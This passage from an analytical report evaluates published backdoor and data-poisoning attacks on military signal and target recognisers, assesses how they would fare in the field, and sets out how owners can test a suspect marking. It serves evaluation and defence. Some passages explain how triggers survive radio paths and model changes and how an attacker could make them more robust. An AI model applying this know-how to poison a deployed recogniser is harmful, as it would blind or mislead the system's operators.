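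The simulation used 10,000 OFDM symbols (short blocks of signal) with 11 modulation types. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time with 5% of the symbols poisoned. A 2019 phase-rotation attack needed 12% to reach the same rate, and a 2024 attack that adds random patterns needed 15%. Clean accuracy stayed within about two points of an unpoisoned model's.

Those are good figures for the simulation, but the word "physical" covers much less than it appears to.

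| Step | What a physical attack would involve | What Salmi and Bogucka did |
|---|---|---|
| Distorting the signal | A real amplifier | The clipping formula |
| Sending the poisoned signals | A radio link | Simulated fading and noise |
| Labelling them | The owner assigns the labels | The attacker changes them to the target label |
| Training | The owner trains the model | The attacker trains the model |
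| Triggering the backdoor | The trigger passes through the air | Software adds the trigger to received signals |

The need to change labels weakens the argument for the attack. An attacker without access to the dataset cannot edit its labels, and an attacker who edits the labels and trains the model has little need to poison the data by radio.

The last row matters most for practical use. During training, the distorted signals pass through the simulated channel. During testing, the attacker estimates the distortion with a neural network that imitates the amplifier, and transmits this estimate at the same time as someone else's legitimate signal. But the test formula adds the estimate directly to the received samples, with no channel in between.

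Salmi and Bogucka justify this by stating that earlier work showed the fading channel does not affect the triggers. The earlier work is the 2019 paper by Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, which reported success at different noise levels and ran no separate test of fading. It also used a different trigger. A rotation passes through a fixed channel unharmed, for the reason given above, but an added pattern does not:

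$$h * (x + t) = h * x + h * t \neq h * x + t.$$

The receiver gets $h * t$, the trigger as the path has distorted it, while the test gave the classifier $t$.

OFDM samples vary in strength much as random noise does, and at the study's amplifier setting, about $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of a clean signal's samples exceed the simulated amplifier's limit. The trigger is therefore extra clipping in a simulation where every signal is already clipped to some degree. All the signals also passed through the same simulated amplifier. Real radios have different amplifiers, which age and warm up, so an innocent radio with a poor one might set off the backdoor by accident. The simulated receiver also tries to undo the clipping before classification, but methods of this kind usually have to decode the data first. To do that, they need to know the modulation, which the classifier is supposed to identify.

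A second study, *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026), partly addresses the objection about the channel. The trigger is a pattern added where the classifier is most sensitive, and the marked signals go through simulated fading and a random phase shift in both training and testing. The attack succeeded 68.7% of the time at −16 dB and 80.3% at 16 dB, where one of the two earlier attacks did just as well (80.5%). The new attack's rates are clearly lower than the 95% in the amplifier study. The channel is an obvious candidate for the reason, but it may not be the only one, since the triggers and simulations also differ.

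The study reports a poisoning ratio of about 4%, but this is the share of each recording that the trigger occupies (20 of 512 samples), not the share of recordings that the attacker poisoned. It is therefore not comparable with the 5% in the amplifier study.

### High success in heavy noise

Several of these studies report attack success rates that hardly change as noise increases, although noise should weaken a transmitted trigger. Doubling the distance to a transmitter in open space cuts the received power to a quarter, a loss of 6 dB, while the receiver's own noise stays the same. A trigger that arrives with a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB from 10 kilometres away arrives at 2 dB from 20 kilometres and at −4 dB from 40.

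This is hard to believe at the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. In the second study by Salmi and Bogucka, the trigger is at least 15 dB weaker than the signal that carries it. At −16 dB, that signal is 40 times weaker than the noise, so the trigger is about 1,260 times weaker. A detector can recover some of this difference by averaging, but over 64 samples, the longest stretch the study considers, the trigger would still be about 20 times weaker than the noise. Combining all 14 symbols of a recording would make the trigger and the noise roughly equal in strength, and even a perfect detector could not reliably recognize the trigger at that level.

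A success rate of 68.7% therefore probably has another source. If a training set has 11 modulation types in equal numbers and the attacker relabels 5% of all recordings as the target type, that type's share rises from 9.1% to 14.1%, while each of the others drops to about 8.6%. When a signal is too noisy for the model to tell the types apart, the model's best guess is the most common label, which is now the target type. It will therefore give the target label to nearly every very noisy signal, with or without a trigger.

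Clean accuracy wouldn't reveal this bias toward the target label, because a model that cannot tell 11 types apart is right about 9% of the time whichever label it prefers. The evaluator needs to know how often *unmarked* signals at the same noise level receive the target label. That rate is one of the four cells in the comparison of clean and poisoned models, but the published measures leave it out. The same bias may explain part of the steady attack success in the 2019 study and in the amplifier study, which reports rates above 92% from −8 to 10 dB.

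### What the radio path does to a trigger

The fuller formula that Huang and colleagues give is a convenient list of what can go wrong. The received sample at time step $k$ is

$$y(k) = A\,e^{j(2\pi f_0 kT + \theta_k)} \sum_l x(l)\,h(kT - lT + \epsilon_T T) + g(k).$$

In this formula, $A$ is the unknown strength of the received signal, $f_0$ the frequency difference between transmitter and receiver, $\theta_k$ the phase jitter, $h$ the effect of the path, $\epsilon_T$ the timing error, $T$ the time between symbols, and $g$ the noise.

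Echoes can weaken or strengthen a transmitted trigger, because radio waves reach a receiver both directly and by reflection from hills, buildings and vehicles. At a million samples per second, a reflection that travels 300 metres farther arrives one sample late. Suppose the trigger alternates between +1 and −1 and the late copy has 0.8 times the amplitude of the direct one. After the first sample, the sum alternates between −0.2 and +0.2, so the trigger loses four fifths of its amplitude. If the trigger stayed at +1, the echo would raise it to 1.8. The effect depends on both the trigger and the reflection, and it changes when the transmitter or receiver moves.

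If the emitter marks its own signal, the trigger and the signal travel the same path and suffer the same echoes. If a second transmitter sends the trigger from somewhere else, the receiver gets

$$y = h_x * x + h_t * t + g,$$

with a different path for each. A path half a wavelength longer, about 6 centimetres for Wi-Fi at 2.4 GHz, turns the trigger upside down relative to the signal. In the 2025 study of pre-trained models, Zhao, Wang and colleagues used upside-down copies of some triggers as separate triggers, meant to produce a different wrong identity. Over the air, moving the attacker's antenna by a few centimetres could switch one into the other.

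**Frequency offset.** No two radios run at exactly the same frequency. If a transmitter and a receiver at 1 GHz differ by one part in a million, the offset is 1,000 cycles per second, and the phase turns by 46 degrees during a recording of 128 samples at a million samples per second. Cheap components can be ten times worse. A trigger defined by a fixed phase would have its phase spread around the whole circle. A receiver can estimate the offset and remove it, but a second transmitter adds its own offset, and correcting one leaves the other.

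**Timing.** A classifier receives a window of samples that may start anywhere in the signal. If an attacker repeats a 40-sample burst, like the one in the hidden backdoor, every 128 samples, a 128-sample window contains the whole burst for 89 of the 128 possible starting points (70%) and splits it in two for the rest. Huang and colleagues placed their trigger at random positions, which should make the model more tolerant of such shifts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues used one fixed position in the LIME study. This is reasonable for Wi-Fi and LoRa, whose packets begin with a known pattern that the receiver uses to align its recording, but an eavesdropper on an unfamiliar signal may not know where a packet begins.

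Each receiver filters and scales the signal and adds small flaws of its own. Zhao, Wang and colleagues reduced their LoRa recordings from 1,024 samples to 256 to fit the models and then inserted the trigger, but a transmitted trigger would have to survive that reduction. Receiver effects are a bigger problem for transmitter identification, because the fingerprint is itself a set of tiny distortions, and a model trained on one receiver's recordings may have partly learned that receiver's flaws. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025) compares attacks on fingerprinting by the assumptions they need. One attack requires channel conditions similar to those of the legitimate device, and another requires a path without separate echoes.

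An attacker could make a trigger more robust by poisoning the data with recordings made over many paths and receivers, just as camera researchers photograph an object from many angles. The emitter's owner could do this simply by transmitting in different places for a long time. However, each poisoned recording would then have to be captured over the air, and none of these studies has measured how many it would take.

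### No trigger sent over the air, and no radars

| Study | Task | Labels | How the trigger reached the model in testing | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davaslioglu and Sagduyu | Modulation | Altered | Rotation of stored recordings | Digital insertion |
| Huang and colleagues | Modulation | Correct | Added to stored recordings | Digital insertion |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Transmitter | Altered | Added to stored recordings of real devices | Digital insertion |
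| Tang and colleagues | Both | Altered or correct | Inserted in received samples, as malware would | Digital insertion |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Transmitter | None; the attacker alters a published model | Added to stored recordings of real devices | Digital insertion |
| Salmi and Bogucka, amplifier | Modulation | Altered | Added to simulated received signals | Digital insertion, after simulated training signals |
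| Salmi and Bogucka, second study | Modulation | Altered | Sent through a simulated channel | Simulated sensing |

The gesture radar that learned to respond to an aluminium plate is still the closest thing to a live test at radio frequencies, but its trigger was an object rather than a transmitted signal. Testing a transmitted trigger would not be hard. Several of these groups already own software-defined radios, which can transmit any waveform a computer supplies, and two of them used such equipment to record their own devices. Sending a signal that carries the trigger from one radio to another across a room would cost very little, and a field trial would need only more distance.

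None of the seven attacks targets a model that identifies radars, which is probably the most important emitter-recognition task for an armed force. Some of the results may carry over to radar, because a radar's owner controls its waveform. The owner could mark the radar's pulses and use correct-label poisoning for as long as the other side was recording them.

The triggers may not carry over to radar so easily. Many radars run their amplifiers at full power, which already flattens every pulse, so extra clipping would make little difference. Radar pulses also last microseconds and arrive at intervals, and many recognisers work from measurements of each pulse, such as its length, frequency and time of arrival, rather than from raw samples. A small change to the phase of a few samples would disappear in those measurements. Anyone claiming that a trigger works on radar would have to show that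 it changes something the recogniser receives.

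## Estimating how often a trigger would work in the field

Most published attack success rates come from experiments in which the trigger is easy to see. In a real encounter, the attack can also fail because the owner has changed the model since the poisoning, the crew has covered the trigger marking, or the vehicle is too far away for the sensor to pick the marking out. An evaluator can make a rough field estimate by adjusting the published rate for the probability of each of these problems.

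### Four conditions that must all hold

A trigger works in a particular encounter only if

1. the backdoor has survived in the model that the owner deployed,
2. the marking is intact and in place,
3. the sensor sees it clearly enough, and
4. the model responds with the attacker's answer.

(For a transmitted trigger, the second condition is that the transmitter sends the waveform as designed.) Let $s$, $m$, $v$ and $r$ be the probabilities of these four conditions, each worked out for cases in which the earlier ones hold. The chance that the trigger works is then

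$$P = s \times m \times v \times r.$$

For example, suppose the four values are 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.34, so a trigger with a reported success rate of 90% would work in about a third of encounters. Nobody has published all four values for a military recogniser, and most evaluators will have to guess at least two of them.

The reported rate usually gives only $r$, but a physical test already includes part of $v$, so multiplying its result by $v$ would count some losses twice. The evidence level shows which factors are still missing.

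| Evidence level of the reported rate | Already included | Still to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Digital insertion | Response | Survival, marking, sensor |
| Simulated sensing | Response and part of the sensor's effect | Survival, marking, whatever the simulation omits |
| Staged physical test | Response and sensor, in the conditions tested | Survival, wear and covering, other distances and angles |
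| Field trial of the deployed model | All four, in the conditions sampled | Other places, seasons and opponents |

### Conditions that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes the earlier conditions are met, and separate estimates usually don't. Suppose that in dry weather the marking is always intact and the sensor detects it 90% of the time, while in mud the figures are 80% and 30%. If half of all encounters are muddy, the averages are 0.9 and 0.6, as in the example. But both conditions hold in 57% of encounters, not 54%, because mud makes both less likely. The overall estimate rises from 0.34 to 0.36.

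The relationship can also be negative. Markings on parked vehicles suffer less wear, but crews are more likely to put nets over them. If the marking is intact on 80% of moving vehicles and visible on 90% of those, and the corresponding figures for parked vehicles are 100% and 30%, the averages are the same but the overall estimate falls to 0.32.

These changes are small, but larger ones are possible. In the example, the four conditions fail in 30%, 10%, 40% and 10% of encounters. If the failures never overlap, one condition fails in 90% of encounters and the trigger works in 10%. If they overlap as much as possible, it works in 60%. An evaluator who knows just the four separate rates can conclude only that the trigger works in 10% to 60% of encounters.

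Survival needs separate treatment because it is settled once, when the owner deploys the model, and the result applies to every later encounter. In the example, there is a 70% chance that the trigger works in about half of encounters and a 30% chance that it never works. The probability of at least one success in ten encounters is therefore 70%, not the 98% that results from treating the 0.34 as an independent chance each time.

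### What happens to the backdoor before deployment

Owners often adapt a network before they use it. They may fine-tune it by continuing its training on a small set of their own images, or prune it by removing connections or units that seem to do little. They may also quantise it, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or distil it, training a new, often smaller "student" network to copy the outputs of the original "teacher". In all the experiments below, researchers added the triggers to images by computer.

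| Change to the model | What the researchers attacked | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantisation | Two small image classifiers | 99.8% and 99.4% |
| 4-bit quantisation, simulated | The same two | 91.0% and 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning or pruning with 5% clean data, best general method | Detectors of everyday objects and of road signs | Median 94.5% and 65.3% |
| Repair designed for detectors, same data | The same detectors | Median 16.3% and 3.7% |
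| Distillation on clean data | Image classifiers | Almost zero |

The quantisation results come from *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025), which used a white square in the corner of each image as the trigger. Converting the network to 8-bit changed clean accuracy and attack success by less than a tenth of a point each. This is less surprising given that the software function they used converts only certain kinds of layer by default, and their network probably has just one of them, at the very end.

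The 4-bit test is more informative and covered the whole network. On small photographs, clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 52.7%, while attack success fell only from 99.8% to 91.0%. A network that damaged may also give the target label to many unmarked images, so part of the 91.0% could come from a general bias toward that label. On road signs, neither measure changed by more than half a percentage point. Pandey and Ye also cite attacks that stay dormant until someone quantises the model, in which case $s$ would be higher after compression. An evaluator should test the compressed version that will run in the field.

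Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. *BadDet+* fine-tuned its own backdoored road-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and the disappearance attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time in most runs. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) then designed a repair for detectors in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. It searches for small changes to an image that make an object vanish or change class, and trains the detector to resist them. Without knowledge of the trigger, it reduced median attack success to 26.9% and 10.8% with a quarter of the clean data.

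The repair did not fully restore the detector. With the full clean set, repaired detectors correctly recognised marked objects at a median rate of 67.6% for everyday objects and 86.1% for road signs. Average precision on clean images also fell by up to a tenth of its former value. These were strong backdoors because the attacker had controlled the training in most of the attacks. A backdoor planted only by poisoning data might be easier to remove, though this probably depends on how much of the data is poisoned. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that fine-tuning worked less well on classifiers when 1% of the images were poisoned than when 10% were. At 10%, the network represented triggered and clean images so differently that a small adjustment could separate them.

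Distillation seems to be the most effective of these changes. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that several ordinary backdoors worked almost perfectly in the teacher but almost never in a student trained on clean data, because clean images rarely activate the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. The same paper describes a backdoor that survives by relying on features that clean images do use. Physical triggers may be closer to this second kind, since Wenger and colleagues found that faces with real accessories activated a network similarly to bare faces, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.86. Nobody in these experiments distilled a model with a physical trigger, so an evaluator can't assume that $s$ is zero.

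If the trigger still works on a detector 65% of the time after fine-tuning, the backdoor has survived with a lower $r$, so the 65% is not a value of $s$. If the evaluator can test the deployed model, a single measured rate replaces $s$ and $r$, which removes the largest guess from the estimate.

### From edited images to real markings and new sensors

*BadDet+* is one of the few papers that directly measure how much less effective a trigger is on a real object than in a digitally edited image. The researchers trained four detectors on road-sign photographs with blue squares added by computer, then tested them on photographs of real signs with real markings. The table shows how often the detectors missed a marked sign.

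| Detector | Added by computer | Real marking | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94% | 60% | 0.64 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 62% | 0.65 |
| YOLOv5 | 93% | 66% | 0.71 |
| DINO | 98% | 85% | 0.87 |

The measure counts any missed sign as a success, including signs the detector would have missed without a backdoor. As a rough control, a Faster R-CNN detector poisoned with an older attack that failed almost completely missed about 0.5% of the marked real signs, so ordinary misses probably account for very little of the 62%. For FCOS, the success rate was about 15% even with the weaker attacks, so some of its 60% may be ordinary misses.

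An evaluator who has only a digital result for a similar flat marking could multiply it by roughly 0.65 to 0.85 to estimate the field rate. The multiplier would need to be lower for a marking on a distant vehicle. Attacks that change the label also suppress the true label less reliably on real objects. With the FCOS detector, the attacker's label still appeared on 85% of marked real signs, but the true label appeared on 44%, up from 7% in the edited images. At least 29% of the real signs therefore received both labels.

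Changing the sensor matters less than one might expect, at least at close range. Wenger and colleagues' bandana backdoor still worked on video from a different phone. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) studied event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The researchers used a public dataset to plant backdoors in gesture recognisers, then recorded four people with a camera of different specifications. They report very high attack success in some settings, even when the real trigger did not match the digital one.

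An unpoisoned model correctly classified 76.4% of the 89 new recordings without the trigger and 61.5% of the 78 with it. The trigger noticeably reduced the model's accuracy but rarely produced the attacker's label, which the model gave to 9.0% of the triggered recordings.

### When the recogniser itself gets worse

Recognisers perform much worse in new conditions than on the benchmarks their developers use. The radar network that Shaya trained on civilian vehicles in two simple scenes scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in three cluttered ones. Even a trigger that worked every time in the cluttered scenes could lower accuracy by at most 22.8 percentage points, because the network already misclassified the other images. The attacker might still benefit by replacing varied errors with one useful label.

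The radar's height also matters. Shaya trained networks on the same number of images per vehicle but from different downward angles, then tested each network at angles missing from its training set. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle.

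Gaps in the training data can also produce errors that look like those caused by a planted target label. When only a few vehicle types had no training images at the test angle, accuracy on those types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. The network labeled most vehicles of those types as types it had seen at that angle. An evaluator who found this pattern in the field might wrongly suspect poisoning.

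A backdoor can work well in physical tests even when the recogniser performs poorly. In *DiffPhysBA*, an unpoisoned model for re-identifying people scored 61.19% in the physical test, yet the attack on the same kind of model succeeded 94.4% of the time. The paper attributes the lower physical success it reports elsewhere to the recognisers' poor generalisation. Both effects are plausible, because conditions that spoil recognition can leave a large trigger effective but also degrade a subtle one.

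Automatic target recognition on drones in Ukraine has an average range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions, up from 300 metres, according to a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A small trigger would have a shorter range, because the camera can't pick out a small marking from as far away as it can the vehicle. The system may therefore identify a tank correctly from far away and begin to misread it as the drone approaches, and an operator could notice the label change.

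### Decisions over several frames

Many systems combine answers from several images before they report anything. If each of five frames independently fools the model with probability $p$, the chance that the attacker wins a majority vote is

$$V(p) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five frames are fooled. With $p = 0.7$, they add up to $0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168$, or about 0.84. With $p = 0.4$, the total is about 0.32. Voting moves the error rate away from 0.5, and using more frames strengthens the effect. A majority vote over 25 independent frames would raise 0.7 to 0.98 and lower 0.4 to 0.15.

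Other rules can change the result far more. A search system may raise an alarm if it finds a vehicle in any one frame, so an attacker has to succeed in all five frames to hide a vehicle but in only one to create a ghost vehicle.

| Success in one frame | Majority of five | All five frames | At least one frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.998 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.77 | Almost 1 |

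All of these numbers assume independent frames, but consecutive video frames are far from independent. At 30 frames a second, five frames span about an eighth of a second, during which the vehicle, the mud, the distance and the light hardly change. If the frames always succeed or fail together, 0.7 stays 0.7 under every voting rule in the table. Radar has the same problem because, as Shaya notes, images of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates.

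Real cases fall somewhere in between, and the average success rate per frame can be misleading. Suppose the trigger works in every frame in half of encounters and in 40% of frames in the other half. The average per frame is 0.7, but the trigger defeats a majority vote in $(1 + 0.32)/2$, or 66%, of encounters. The vote slightly reduces the attacker's success, whereas the simple formula predicts a rise to 84%.

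The voting formula should also cover only the factors that can differ between frames. In the invented example, all five frames share the same model and the same marking, so only the last two factors can vary. Their product is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ per frame, which a vote raises to about 0.57 if the frames are otherwise independent. The overall probability is then $0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.57$, or about 0.36. Putting the product of all four factors, 0.34, into the voting formula would give 0.22, which is much too low.

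*CIS-BA* (2025), which uses the spatial relationship between objects as its trigger, reports almost 100% success in four videos and a drop of 5% in two others with more extreme angles and longer distances. Each video may contain hundreds of frames, but the test is closer to six encounters than to thousands.

### Several sensors

A second sensor helps most when a separate model processes its data and the system compares the two models' answers. If either model can raise an alarm, an attacker must fool both to hide a vehicle. If the attacker has a 50% chance of fooling each model, the attack succeeds 25% of the time when the failures are independent and up to 50% when dust or smoke determines both outcomes. If only one model has the backdoor, the other still detects the vehicle.

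Many modern systems instead feed all the sensors into one network. Poisoning one sensor's data may then be enough. *BadFusion* (2024) attacked detectors that combine a camera with lidar by adding triggers only to the camera images, which made the detectors draw boxes of the wrong size or miss objects. Earlier camera triggers succeeded much less often against the same kind of detector, so combining sensors did help against attacks not designed for it. The lidar panel of Chaturvedi and colleagues, described in the section on cameras, also worked on a combined detector.

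Detectors that combine sensors can also fail when the sensors are merely out of sync. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack called DejaVu, in which delaying the lidar by a single frame reduced a detector's mean average precision by 88.5%, even though the camera was working normally. An evaluator should therefore find out whether the system combines the sensors' separate decisions or their raw data, and should not multiply the sensors' failure rates if it combines raw data.

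### Human review

If a person checks the output, the estimate needs a fifth factor, the probability that they miss the error. If a reviewer catches half the errors, the example's 0.34 becomes 0.17. How many they catch depends on the kind of error. A reviewer can see that a box labelled "truck" contains a tank, or that a ghost marks an empty field. When the detector misses a vehicle, nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

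Some review processes would still find a vehicle that a trigger hides from the software. In РБК-Україна's *Розробник БпЛА пояснив, як машинний зір знижує навантаження на операторів розвіддронів*, a Ukrainian-language news report, a project manager at the drone maker TAF Industries says reconnaissance crews fly over the same area for months, comparing each flight with the last to look for new tracks, fresh trenches and changes in the terrain. Analysts at a command post watch the video again and compare it with other intelligence. Software highlights shapes that resemble vehicles, as a safety net. A trigger could remove the highlight, but the vehicle and its tracks would still be in the video.

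However, the software is there because the work is exhausting, and tired reviewers probably rely on its highlights more. A disappearance attack would then work best when reviewers are most tired, so multiplying by an average catch rate would underestimate how often it succeeds. At night the crews have only thermal cameras, which show a running engine clearly but few other details that could help a reviewer check a label.

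Some weapons have no reviewer. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, writes that late-2025 versions of Russia's V2U drone had no external communications hardware, so no operator could have intervened. For such a system the fifth factor is 1. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain for the foreseeable future, partly because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could malfunction and threaten its own side or civilians. Even with an operator, the drone may search for the target by itself after being guided to an area, so the operator may never see the image that the model misreads.

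### Ordinary objects that set off the backdoor

The chain covers only encounters in which the attacker uses the trigger, but similar objects can activate the backdoor by accident. As the section on cameras described, the sunglasses backdoor of Wenger and colleagues responded to other accessories 20% of the time on average, and the bandana backdoor responded much more often.

The rate of accidental activation matters because ordinary objects can greatly outnumber triggers. In another invented example, a recogniser examines 10,000 vehicles in a month, 5% of them carry something resembling the trigger, and 20% of those set it off. The owner sees 100 unexplained errors. If the attacker marks ten vehicles that month and the trigger works 34% of the time, the backdoor produces three or four intended errors. The accidental errors would give the owner a good chance of finding the problem first, and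 many would affect vehicles the attacker had no interest in hiding.

An attacker can reduce accidental activations with extra work. When Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas to the training data, accidental activations fell sharply but did not stop. To do the same with vehicles, the attacker would have to supply many more images, including correctly labelled ones of harmless markings. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* proposed finding poisoned images in public collections. Choosing a common object as the trigger makes this easier, but it also makes accidental activations more likely.

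Unexplained errors do not prove that a model was poisoned, since *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* found backdoor-like weaknesses in models that nobody had attacked.

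## Designing a trial that could confirm or refute a trigger

An owner who suspects that a marking sets off a backdoor can test the marking directly on the model, which replaces several of the guesses in a field estimate with measurements. An owner can also run the trial on a separate copy of the model with a deliberately planted trigger to find out what an attacker could achieve. Both kinds of trial have little precedent. *BadDet+* criticises earlier backdoor attacks on detectors for lacking physical validation. DARPA, describing its SABER programme on attacks against battlefield AI, says that researchers usually test such attacks with "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield.

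### Writing the question down first

Before the trial begins, the owner should record the model version, the marking to be tested, the wrong answer it is expected to cause, the test conditions, the number of passes and what counts as a success. For example, the trial might test whether a certain panel makes the deployed model report tanks as trucks at distances between 300 metres and 1 kilometre.

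The owner should also decide in advance which results would confirm or refute the trigger. One possible rule is to treat the trigger as confirmed if the suspect model's true error rate is almost certainly above 50% and a clean model's is almost certainly below 30%. The trigger would be refuted if the suspect model's rate is almost certainly below 20%, and any other result would be inconclusive. Without such a rule, an owner can read almost any result as support for the original suspicion.

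When DARPA launched the SABER programme, it hypothesised that a red team (people who play the attacker) with the latest techniques and tools can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a control team without them (DARPA, 2025).

The model must not change during the trial, because if someone retrains it halfway through, the two halves will test different models. The US Department of Defense's *Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems, requires test plans to state when and how often developers train the models, including during test events. The manual also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model for other hardware, which is a reason to test the version the owner will field.

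### Clean models and unrelated markings

The two-by-two comparison of clean and suspect models needs little extra fieldwork, since the owner can run every recording through both. This does not work for a system that steers its sensor according to the model's output, because a recording made with one model does not show what the sensor would have recorded with the other.

A clean model may be hard to obtain. An owner with the training data can remove the suspect examples and train again, preferably several times. According to the manual, test organisations should help write contracts that give them access to the training data, trained parameters and training methods. If the supplier refuses access, the owner can compare the suspect model with one from another supplier. The manual lists this method, differential testing, which treats disagreement between similar systems as a sign of a fault.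 Here, though, the models might disagree because their designs differ rather than because one was poisoned.

The vehicles need passes with no marking, with the suspected trigger, and with an unrelated marking of the same size and material in the same place. For a thermal trigger, the unrelated marking could be an equally warm board of a different shape. For a transmitted trigger, it could be a burst of equal power and length with different content.

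*Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero, 2019) shows why both controls are needed. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero printed three patches meant to hide a vase from an unpoisoned detector and mounted them in turn on a clear plastic sheet between the vase and the camera. They also tried a plain square of white paper. They scored each by taking the share of frames in which the detector found the vase without a patch and subtracting the share with one, averaged over all conditions. The designed patches scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135. The white paper scored 0.241, so it hid the vase better than one of the designs.

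The detector sometimes failed with no patch present. With the vase an inch behind the plastic under an LED lamp, it missed the vase in all 500 frames. Adding the white paper made it find the vase in all 500. A trial without unmarked passes at that distance would have counted the detector's own failures as part of the patch's effect or, in this case, hidden the fact that the paper helped.

A trial that finds nothing needs one more control. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against evasion attacks, recommends building deliberately broken models and checking that the attack succeeds against them. Similarly, the owner can plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a spare copy of the model and run it through the same trial. If the trial misses that backdoor, its failure to find one in the suspect model is weak evidence that the suspect model is clean. The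 owner has to keep such copies away from any system in service.

### Varying the conditions

| Condition | What the passes should include |
|---|---|
| Aspect angle | All sides of the vehicle, in equal sectors, and every height from which the sensor will look |
| Range | From the farthest distance at which the model recognises an unmarked vehicle to the closest distance of use |
| Weather | Dry, wet and hazy conditions |
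| Time of day | Day and night and, for thermal cameras, the hours when vehicle and ground are about equally warm |
| Wear | New, dirty and partly covered markings |

The trial should use several separately made copies of the marking. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, attributes the difficulty of reproducing physical attacks to differences in material and print quality. In *DETOUR*, a trigger's success also dropped sharply as it moved away from its training positions. If the owner found the suspect marking on a vehicle, the trial should start with the marking in that exact position, because failure elsewhere is only weak evidence against a trigger.

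Eight sectors of angle, three ranges, two kinds of weather, day and night, and new and worn markings make 192 combinations. Testing three kinds of marking once in each combination would take 576 passes. Most owners will have to make fewer passes and spread them evenly, so that 30 passes with the trigger include 15 at night, 10 at each range and about four in each sector. This gives a fair average but little information about any one sector, since four successes in four passes are compatible with a true rate as low as 51%.

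The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that classical test design assumes performance changes smoothly between tested points, which often isn't true of machine-learning models. The guidebook therefore suggests measuring average performance with a planned set of tests and searching for the worst cases separately, with a red team that chooses each test based on the result of the last one. The two sets of results belong in separate tables, because the number of failures a team finds by searching for them doesn't measure how often failures occur.

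The order of the passes also matters outdoors. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero always recorded the scene without a patch first, which is harmless in a room with fixed lamps. If an owner ran all the unmarked passes in the morning and all the marked ones at noon, the change in sunlight could cause part of the difference. Running the passes in random order guards against this. Hiding which marking each pass carried from whoever scores the recordings also helps, because it keeps the scorer's expectations from affecting the results.

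### Passes, not frames

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero observe that researchers usually report the percentage of frames in which a physical attack succeeded. In their own tests, each extra frame added little information because it nearly always repeated the previous result. They recorded 500 frames of each of 80 arrangements, which combined four patches, five distances, two positions and two lamps. In 53 of the 80, the detector found the vase either in every frame or in none.

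At 15 inches under the LED lamp, the detector never found the vase when the white paper was in the centre, but found it in 490 of 500 frames when the paper was slightly to the right.

A standard formula converts repeated measurements into an equivalent number of independent ones. If there are $n$ groups of $m$ measurements, and $\rho$ is the correlation between measurements in the same group, the equivalent number is

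$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

In the white-paper results, $\rho$ is about 0.9, so the 10,000 frames give about as much information as 22 independent ones. That is close to the number of arrangements that produced them, which was 20.

The trial should count independent passes, with the sensor leaving, returning and approaching the vehicle again each time. Each pass gets one result, and the natural choice is whatever the whole system would have reported to its operator after any voting across frames.

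Passes can also be correlated. If 30 passes cover six vehicles, five passes each, and results for the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the equivalent of 10 independent passes. Using more vehicles, and more copies of the marking refitted between passes, improves a trial more than extra flights over the same tank.

### What 27 successes in 30 passes can show

An observed rate of 90% could come from a trigger whose true rate is higher or lower. A 95% interval gives the plausible range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of trials. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ independent passes, the Wilson interval is

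$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.9$ and $n = 30$, the centre is 0.855 and the half-width 0.111, so the interval runs from 74% to 97%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives 79% to 101%, which has an impossible upper limit.

| What the report counts | Successes | 95% interval |
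|---|---|---|
| 10 passes | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 30 passes | 27 | 74% to 97% |
| 100 passes | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 300 passes | 270 | 86% to 93% |
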